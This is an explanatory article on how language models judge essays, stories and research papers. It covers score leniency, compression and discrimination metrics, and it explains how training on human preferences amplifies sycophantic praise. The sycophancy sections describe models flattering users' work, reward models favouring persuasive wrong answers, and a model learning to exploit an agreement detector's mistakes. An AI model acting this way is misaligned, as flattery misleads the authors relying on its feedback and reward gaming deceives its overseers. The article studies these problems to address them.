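# Training language models to give discriminating critical judgments of creative and scholarly work

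## What makes a critical judgment discriminating

A critical judgment of a piece of writing is discriminating when it reliably separates better work from worse. Teachers, editors and referees have long made such judgments about essays, fiction and research papers. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, now grade student essays, comment on stories and review papers submitted to conferences. Their prose is usually fluent, but their verdicts are often a poor guide to which work is stronger. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of automated reviewing, that models not adapted to the task tend towards "overly positive and generic feedback".

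Peter Mountford, a novelist who coaches other writers, tested ChatGPT's writing coach and described the results in an article for James River Writers, a writers' organisation. He first submitted one of his own stories, which the program gave 9 out of 10 and called insightful, impactful and resonant. He then submitted a "meandering and almost unreadable" story by an eighth-grader he had once taught. The program gave it 8 out of 10 and described it with the same three words. This is one writer's trial with a handful of texts, and the stronger story did get the higher mark. Whether the one-point gap is meaningful depends on how much the program's mark for the same story would change on a second reading.

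### How a model learns to judge

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its internal numerical settings to make the word that actually came next more probable. At this stage, the model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a Llama model from Meta with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush, followed by fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

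Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with good responses, and the model learns to respond in the same way, again by predicting the next word. To train a reviewer, they can use manuscripts paired with expert reviews. OpenReviewer, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues survey, was fine-tuned on 79,000 such reviews. This training mainly teaches the style and structure of a review, which a model can learn without learning to tell a sound paper from a flawed one.

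In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a separate procedure scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a critique of a short story is right, so for critiques developers use human preferences. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a reward model on many of these preference pairs so that it can give a text a numerical score, then use its scores to train the main model. OpenAI established this sequence of examples, reward model and reinforcement learning with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion internal settings to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

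Suppose a reward model gives two texts the scores r₁ and r₂. The standard method treats 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) as the probability that people prefer the first text, and adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score would not change the probability. A reward model therefore learns to discriminate between work that raters liked and work they disliked, but the work they liked may not be the better work.

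A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. Most model judges can explain their verdicts. Developers also use them as reward models, in which case the model being trained gets no reward for anything the judge fails to notice.

### A linear model of a judge

One can write the score s that a judge gives to a work as

s = a + bq + e

Here q is the quality of the work, on the same scale as the score. The term a is severity, or how low or high the judge scores on average whatever the work, with positive values for lenient judges and negative values for severe ones. The factor b is how much the judge's scores change with quality. If one work is two points better than another, a judge with b = 1 scores it two points higher, while a judge with b = 0.3 scores it only 0.6 higher. A b well below 1 is compression, the use of a narrower part of the scale than the differences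 in quality warrant. The term e is noise, with a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ.

Nobody observes q directly, so researchers use a proxy, such as the average of several human scores or whether a conference accepted the work. They may also use a planted flaw, a defect they add to a work so that they know what a critic should find.

Specialists in educational measurement use a related but more careful equation, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one version to summaries scored by people and models. In this version, the log-odds of a summary getting a given score rather than the one just below it equal the summary's quality, minus the judge's severity, minus the difficulty of the aspect being judged, minus a threshold for that step. The version has no terms for differences in how compressed or erratic each judge's scores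 are. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) builds on extensions that add terms for each judge's response style and consistency, which correspond roughly to b and σ.

Take two works of quality 4 and 8. The judge's score for the better work minus the score for the weaker one is 4b plus the difference between two noise terms. Severity has dropped out, because the judge adds the same a to both. If the noise terms are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the probability that the better work gets the higher score is

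Φ(4b / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. For a given pair of works, then, everything depends on b/σ.

| Judge | a | b | σ | Average scores for the two works | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 and 8 | 99.8% |
| Lenient | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 and 11 | 99.8% |
| Compressed | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 6.2 and 7.4 | 80% |
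| Compressed but steady | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.2 and 7.4 | 99.8% |

Leniency doesn't affect the ranking here, as long as the scale has room. On a scale that stops at 10, the lenient judge's 11 becomes a 10, so works of quality 8 and 9 would both tend to get full marks, and leniency compresses the scores at the top. The compressed judge puts the weaker work first one time in five. If the noise in the scores shrinks along with the gaps between them, compression doesn't harm the ranking, provided the judge can report fractions. If it can only report whole numbers, works of quality 6 and 8 would often both get a 7.

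*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found a very small b in reviews written entirely by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It almost always rated conference papers between 6 and 7, and its ratings hardly rose from the weakest papers to the strongest. The marks for Mountford's two stories are harder to interpret because they depend on how much the writing coach's marks vary between readings. If the true gap between the stories' average marks is one point and repeated readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the coach discriminates very well. If the standard deviation is a full point, one reading of each story puts them in the right order 76% of the time.

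### Measuring discrimination

The percentages in the table are values of the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen strong work above a randomly chosen weak one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC requires two groups, such as accepted and rejected papers. When works are ranked by quality instead, researchers use a rank correlation, which compares the judge's ordering with a reference ordering and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs that the two orderings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a judge who orders 80% of pairs correctly scores 0.6.

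Both figures depend on the works as well as the judge. The accurate judge in the table drops from 99.8% to 76% when the two works have qualities of 7 and 8. A high AUROC on a mix of excellent and hopeless manuscripts is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on the close cases editors spend their time on.

Neither measure accounts for severity, either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Eleven of the 12 were harsher than the human reference, so the inflation that researchers have measured in model reviews of papers is not universal among model judges.

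A judge's severity matters when its score alone decides an outcome. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, which averaged 148 points lower. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, so Sunkavalli repeated the test on a set of English essays with two trained raters, taking one rater as the standard. The median model judge wrongly failed 66% of the essays, while the other rater wrongly failed 4%.

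An editor with a pile of manuscripts can compare one judge's scores with each other, so any constant bias in them cancels out. An author who wants advice on a single manuscript has only one score and nothing to compare it with, and a pupil who gets 8 out of 10 has little reason to rewrite.

The usual remedy is calibration, adjusting a judge's scores so that a given number means the same as it does for a reference group of judges. Conference organisers have also tried it on human reviewers. In the linear model, one estimates a and b from works that people have already scored and converts each new score to (s − a)/b. Correcting Nova Lite's average offset using 100 human-scored essays cut wrongful fails from 56% to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. But calibration cannot repair poor discrimination. Dividing by 0.3 restores the full spread of the compressed judge's scores, but it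 also increases the noise from 1 to 3.3, and the judge still gets one pair in five wrong.

Averaging repeated scores from the same judge removes only part of the noise. In Sunkavalli's analysis of the ENEM scores, differences between a judge's repeated scores of the same essay accounted for 7.8% of the variance, and individual judges' stable disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Averaging many scores from one judge removes the first share but not the second, so the average can still be wrong.

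Compression varies with the task, so an estimate of b from one kind of writing may not hold for another. On two of the four English essay sets, all eleven judges tested were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the pattern was reversed.

A judge who scores several aspects of a work may also show halo, which occurs when one overall impression influences scores that should be separate. Suppose a story's plot deserves 3 and its prose 9, but the judge bases each score one-fifth on the aspect itself and four-fifths on the average of the two. The plot then gets 5.4 and the prose 6.6. The overall mark is still 6, so the ranking of whole stories doesn't change, but the author can no longer see that the plot is the problem. Sunkavalli estimated halo from the correlation between a judge's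 errors on different aspects. Scoring each aspect in a separate request roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained people.

### The score and the written critique

Most reviews contain a score and a text made up of review points, each a self-contained criticism or piece of praise. The text is discriminating if a reader could tell from it which of two works is better without seeing the scores.

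A score can distinguish better work from worse without any help from the written critique. A typical reward model returns only a number, and a judge that marks two stories 4 and 8 may attach the same stock phrases to both. A critique can also identify a weakness that the score doesn't reflect. Mountford gave the writing coach a third story, which he considered mediocre, and it scored 9 out of 10, the same as the first. Yet the critique included suggestions for more narrative coherence and, later, a clearer external conflict, and Mountford agreed that plot was the story's main weakness. These suggestions were mixed in with many vague ones, though, and a writer who did not already know the flaw would have had trouble picking them out.

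A critique can be accurate on every point and still not be discriminating. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested models' feedback on 1,300 stories with planted flaws and found that their comments were specific and mostly correct, but often missed the biggest problem. If a strong story and a weak one each receive five true remarks about small matters, the two critiques look alike.

A persuasive explanation does not show that a score is right. In *When Evaluating Literary Fiction*, the blogger antipodes gave Google's Gemini 3 their own 450,000-word novel, presented as someone else's. The novel scored 87 out of 100, but only 35 after the blogger added one sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times. The model's explanations were articulate and pointed to real weaknesses both times. This is thin evidence, because the blogger ran each prompt only once, on one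 book. The blogger considers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy, as one possible cause.

Because a review's score may not match its text, careful tests measure the two separately. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and made copies with broken logic, for instance by restating a correlation as a cause. Other copies had only harmless changes, such as British spelling. They compared the reviews on the overall score, the share of positive statements and the number of comments about soundness. Broken logic shifted none of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did for any of the automatic reviewers, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. All three measures did shift for a mock reviewer that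 the researchers had told about the flaws, so the measures could register a difference.

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) sets aside a review's score and assesses several qualities of its text separately. It checks how much evidence supports the review's claims, whether its remarks on novelty agree with earlier literature, which flaws it catches, whether it puts the serious ones first, and how useful its advice is. Human reviewers scored 0.975 out of 1 for putting serious flaws ahead of trivial ones, but caught only 31% of the serious flaws in a pool assembled from human and model reviews.

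## How model scores for research papers compare with human scores

Scores are easier to compare than review texts. Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes reviews, scores and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so anyone can have a model score the same papers.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) compared model and human scores for 50 randomly chosen submissions to the 2026 conference, which had rejected 29 of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 and two models that anyone can download and run, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. On a ten-point scale, the human scores averaged 4.3, GPT-5's averaged 6.8, and Llama's and Qwen's both averaged 7.9. Some of this leniency may come from the prompt, which told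 the models to use the two borderline scores, 4 and 5, sparingly.

Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and almost zero for the other two models. GPT-5's scores also varied less. The paper reports them as 6.8 ± 1.0, compared with 4.3 ± 1.9 for the human scores. Dividing each gap by its ± value gives 0.81 for the human reviewers and 0.87 for GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 slightly better at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones.

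That comparison isn't fair either, because the two ± figures measure different spreads. GPT-5 reviewed each paper once, so its 1.0 is the spread across papers. Each paper had about four human reviews, and the human figure of 1.9 only makes sense as the spread of single reviews. The human averages for each paper, which produce the 1.53 gap, have a standard deviation of only about 1.24. The table instead uses the spread within the accepted and rejected groups. The row for a single human reviewer is an estimate based on the 1.9.

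| Scorer | Accepted | Rejected | Gap | Spread within groups | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of about four human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| One human reviewer (estimate) | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.74 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.1 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, and a ratio of 1.5 to about 0.86. One GPT-5 review therefore separated the two groups about as well as one human review, but less well than four human reviews combined. GPT-5's gap and spread were both a little over half of a single reviewer's, so it used a narrower scale without discriminating any worse. With only 50 papers, though, each ratio could easily be off by 0.6. Rescaling would not make Llama or Qwen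 discriminate better, because their gaps were tiny even relative to their own narrow spreads. Their scores correlated with the human averages at −0.01 and 0.13, respectively, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5.

Using acceptance decisions to compare model and human scores is also biased, because the human scores influence those decisions. Area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend decisions, read the reviews first. In data from ICLR 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that one extra point in a paper's average score was associated with about 28 times higher odds of acceptance. The models' scores had no such influence, so the comparison favours the human reviewers. A fairer test would set aside one human reviewer's scores and check whether those or the model's scores agree better with the remaining reviewers' scores.

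### Accepted papers and outstanding ones

Accepted papers differ in quality too. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,128 papers as posters and 224 as talks, called orals. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested whether models could tell orals, posters and rejected papers apart. They took 100 papers from each group, matched by topic, and removed any sign of the decision from the files. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each scored all 300.

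All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, with medians of 6 and 4 for GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers, and 8 and 6 for Gemini. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic counts the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper scores higher. Dividing this count by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC. The published statistics match the published p-values only if the test covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers. On that assumption, the AUROC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human averages.

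Each model gave posters and orals the same median score, whereas the human medians were 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about the same as the human reviewers did but scored orals lower. Gemini scored all three groups higher than the reviewers did. The human averages could distinguish the groups more easily because some reviewers gave a 0 or a 10, which no model did, and because an average of several reviews can take values like 5.33 that a single score cannot.

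In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, half of them accepted. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.71, depending on the model and on whether it received text, page images or both. Accuracy was highest for the papers with the lowest human ratings and close to chance for those with middling ratings.

The models' accept-or-reject decisions varied far more than their rankings. GPT-5.5 accepted 74% of the ICLR papers when it received page images, 50% when it received text and 10% as a coding agent with access to both. The researchers had already adjusted the cut-off scores wherever that improved accuracy. The AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 in all three set-ups, so the set-up mostly changed GPT-5.5's severity.

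### Leniency towards weak papers

The gap between model and human scores can be much larger for some papers than it is on average. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. The model's scores averaged 6.86 and the human scores 5.70. The model's scores were 2.48 points higher than the human scores for ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, but 0.34 points lower for those with a human average of 7.5. Between these two groups, the model's average rose from 5.98 to 7.16 while the human average rose by four points, so b in the linear model is about 0.3.

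Zhu and colleagues also asked what would happen if a conference used these scores directly. They set the pass mark at 5, which at least 95% of accepted posters met on their human scores. The model scored only 21 of 500 rejected papers below 5. Much of this is leniency, so the model's top scores are better evidence that it poorly distinguishes stronger papers from weaker ones. It gave an 8 to 62 (68%) of the 91 papers in ICLR's highest tier, but also to half of all the ICLR papers in the sample.

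For these scores, the researchers asked the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. Without the reference papers, the share of ICLR papers that got an 8 rose from 50% to 66%. Telling the model instead to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee lowered the scores and bunched them more tightly, with 7% of papers getting an 8 and 73% getting a 6.

Open-weight models showed the same pattern more strongly. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave nine of them the full text of papers, and the models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10. The models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated between 0 and 3, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated between 7 and 10. A judge that gave every paper an 8 would do about as well on the highly rated papers, so the small errors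 there don't show that the models recognised good work. In a separate test on 26,391 papers, five of the models saw only the title, keywords and abstract, and no model's scores correlated with the human scores above about 0.15.

Some of this apparent leniency would show up with any second judge, even a human one. Some papers with very low human averages happened to get harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer would tend to score those papers higher. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping papers by their score in one randomly chosen human review, then comparing only the other reviews. They used vocabulary to detect which reviews people had written with a model's help. For papers rated 3 or lower in the randomly chosen review, the model-assisted reviews still gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the purely human ones. The difference disappeared for higher-rated papers.

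The gap between model and human scores was much larger for reviews that GPT-4o wrote on its own than for reviews people wrote with a model's help. On ICLR 2025 submissions with no detectable AI writing, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.6 points above the human ones, but only 0.7 points above them on accepted papers. People who review with a model's help appear to correct much of its leniency, or to use it mainly to polish criticisms they have already formed.

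### Clustering without leniency

A model can score papers within a narrow range without scoring them generously. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024, half accepted and half rejected. They told the models to act as rigorous reviewers and apply the conference's usual acceptance rate. GPT-4o mini's average scores were close to the human ones, while both Gemini models gave lower scores than people did. On ICLR papers, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 4.38, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. Most of the models' scores fell between 3 and 7, while the human averages ranged from about 1 to 9.

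The researchers compared 25 accepted papers with 25 rejected ones for each conference and year. Dividing their Mann–Whitney statistics by the 625 pairs and averaging over the eight sets gives an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-4o mini, 0.63 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.59 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.87 for the human averages. The human scores date from after the authors had replied to their reviewers, so they were even more likely to agree with the decisions.

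A narrow range of scores does not fully explain the models' weakness. On the NeurIPS papers, the scores of the two Gemini models had standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.01, slightly more than the 0.97 of the human averages. Yet their scores were only weakly related to which papers the conference accepted, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.57, against 0.80 for the human averages.

Model-assisted reviews are also less extreme than purely human ones. In Sharma and colleagues' ICLR data, scores from assisted reviews of papers with no detectable AI writing had a standard deviation of 1.55, against 1.74 for purely human reviews. Assisted reviewers gave fewer harsh scores in particular. Their scores fell on the same side of the acceptance line as the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for purely human reviews. Reviewers chose for themselves whether to use a model, so part of the difference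 may come from differences between the two groups of reviewers.

Some measures of agreement reward this kind of hedging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares scores on 504 ICLR 2026 papers by converting them to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average error from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 against the average of a paper's human reviewers, while a held-back human reviewer reached 0.835. On a ten-point scale, their errors were about 1.2 and 1.65 points. But a judge that gave every paper the same middling score would do just as well. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample from the same conference, giving every paper a 4.3 would be off by about one point on average, for an agreement of 0.9. Sonnet 4.6's AUROC of 0.71 for acceptance is more informative, and it is within the range that Konan and colleagues found.

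### Frontier models in late 2026

The models in most of these studies are no longer current. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before the conference had made any decisions, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training. The 2027 review form has four ratings, from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

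Many of the newer models were harsher than human reviewers. On the 24 papers in the main sample, 31% of human reviews were votes to accept. The accept share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. It was 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and between 8% and 33% for the three Gemini 4 models. No OpenAI model went above 29%. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the accept share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved from reject to accept. Severity also changed between model versions in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons of essay graders.

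Inflated scores are therefore mainly a problem of older models. The open-weight models found to inflate scores were also released in 2025 or earlier, and none of these studies tests newer ones. How severe a model is can also depend on the papers it reviews. Opus 4.6 voted to accept 82% of the main sample but 28% of a set of ICLR 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognise. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test, it was no more lenient than people.

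The models differed less in how they ranked papers than in how many they accepted. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points.

Models still compress their scores into a narrower range than people do. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 reviews by people. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, their ratings had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Their percentiles for the same papers had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.72, so the models could make distinctions that their four-point ratings didn't show. Gemini 4 Argon did better on both, with 0.84 for its ratings and 0.92 for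 its percentiles. These figures are rough because the set is so small, and Guo left out papers that a model recognised.

Guo also ran the fairer test, comparing each model's percentiles with the average rating of two human reviewers and doing the same for a third reviewer's ratings. On 99 papers, the rank correlation was 0.44 for Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the single reviewer. On 119 papers, it was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for the single reviewer. The 95% intervals for all three differences between model and reviewer extend slightly below zero. These models probably rank papers at least as well as a single reviewer does, but that is a weak standard because reviewers disagree so much. Guo has already registered tests of the models' scores against the 2027 decisions, which ICLR announces on 16 December 2026.

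Some of the newest models still have trouble identifying outstanding work. Guo gave them 24 papers that had won conference awards in 2025 and 2026, again leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 16 of the 20 papers left for it, and its median percentile was 56.5 for both the award winners and the ordinary submissions in the main sample. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 59 for the award winners and 58 for ordinary submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 put the award winners slightly higher, at 51 against 45. Of the four models Guo compared in this way, only Gemini 4 Argon placed them well above ordinary submissions, at 77 against 58.

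## How training on human preferences comes to reward praise

In the tests on conference papers, models judged strangers' work, but people who ask a chatbot about a story or an essay have often written it themselves, and many want to hear that it is good. Training on human preferences can teach a model to give them that praise. If raters slightly favour pleasing answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and optimisation can make the finished model favour such answers strongly.

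In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with one added sentence, such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive than the originals. The assistants were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

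Feedback sycophancy adds a term for the user's attitude to the linear model of a judge. If every author mentions having written the work, the term is the same for all of them and only makes the judge more lenient. If some authors sound proud and others apologetic, the term varies between works independently of quality, and this noise lowers discrimination. It is hard to tell from this experiment by how much, because GPT-4 judged only which comments were more positive. An assistant that listed the same faults in a kinder tone would also have counted as sycophantic.

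### What raters' choices reward

Suppose raters compare two answers to the author of a weak poem, one praising it and one candid, and choose the praise 62% of the time. A 62% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 under the formula that reward models use. The recorded choices don't include reasons, so the gap is the same whether the raters liked the poem, thought praise was kinder or barely read it.

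Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

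Raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. In the regression, this was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The effect of agreeing with the user was modest, as no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression did not separately measure the effect of praising a user's writing.

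A second test measured whether people and a reward model prefer a correct answer to a well-written wrong one. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers agreeing with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers mostly preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Comparing two critiques of a manuscript is probably harder, since the rater has to read the manuscript and form an opinion of it first.

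### How optimisation amplifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They study agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their first theorem applies to any behaviour, including praise for a weak poem.

Developers want the model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. The usual objective is therefore the average reward minus a cost for drifting, and a number β, the optimisation strength, sets how low that cost is. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by the exponential of its reward r(y):

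new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Theorem 1 states that

change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, also taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if answers showing the behaviour tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than the rest. Optimisation makes the behaviour more common if and only if this covariance is positive.

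Suppose the starting model praises the weak poem half the time, praise earns a reward of 1.0, candour earns 0.5, and β is 2.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Probability × exp | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 50% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 73% |
| Candour | 50% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 27% |

Z is 3.69 + 1.36 = 5.05. The covariance is 3.69 − 0.5 × 5.05 = 1.17, and dividing it by Z gives 0.23, which is the rise from 50% to 73%.

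Only the gap between the two rewards matters, because the odds of praise rise by a factor of exp(β × gap). That factor is 2.72 in the example. With β = 10, it is 148, and the model praises the poem 99% of the time. Even a 56% preference among raters, about the largest effect of any feature in the 2023 regression, corresponds to a gap of 0.24 and would raise praise from 50% to 92% with β = 10.

The same bonus can also make a model less discriminating. Suppose the starting model praises a strong poem 80% of the time and a weak one 50%, and praise earns an extra 0.5 for both. At β = 2, the figures become 92% and 73%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 18. At β = 10, both figures are above 99% and the praise carries almost no information. The bonus is a form of leniency. It multiplies the odds of praise by the same factor for every poem, but the probability of praise can't exceed 100%,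 so the probabilities bunch together near the top, as a lenient judge's scores do.

How much praise increases also depends on how evenly the starting model is split between praise and criticism. If it praised the weak poem only 1% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 2 would raise the figure to just 2.7%. A model that almost always identifies a bad poem as bad is therefore largely protected at moderate strengths.

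Average rewards can mislead developers when optimisation is strong, because praise can become more common even if it earns less on average than candour. For example, if candour always earns 0.5, while nine praising answers in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally charming one, earns 2, the average reward for praise is only 0.2. With β = 0.5, praise falls from 50% of answers to 48%, but with β = 2 it rises to 70%, because the exponential weights the charming answers so heavily.

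Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

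Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, and its effects on sycophancy have been mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed. When the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, sycophancy decreased in two other forms, agreeing with wrong answers and repeating a user's mistakes.

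### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop optimisation from making agreement more common:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average among the rest. They prove that this correction prevents the increase while changing the optimised model as little as possible. In the poem example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.72, so the penalty is 0.5. This lowers the reward for praise to equal the reward for candour, so the model goes back to praising the weak poem half the time. That is still too often, because the penalty removes only the extra praise that optimisation added.

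The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Both methods need a reliable way to detect agreement. The model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief only through what it omits.

Applying the penalty to praise would be harder. Penalising all praise would make the model harsher on strong poems too, so the penalty should apply only to praise for weak poems. But deciding which poems are weak requires a discriminating judge, which is what the developers were trying to train. Rewards designed for critics have to get around this problem.

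Raters may favour responses that match their own beliefs, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They haven't tested this. If they are right, feedback on writing is an especially bad case, because an author who rates a critique of their own story usually already has an opinion of the story.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

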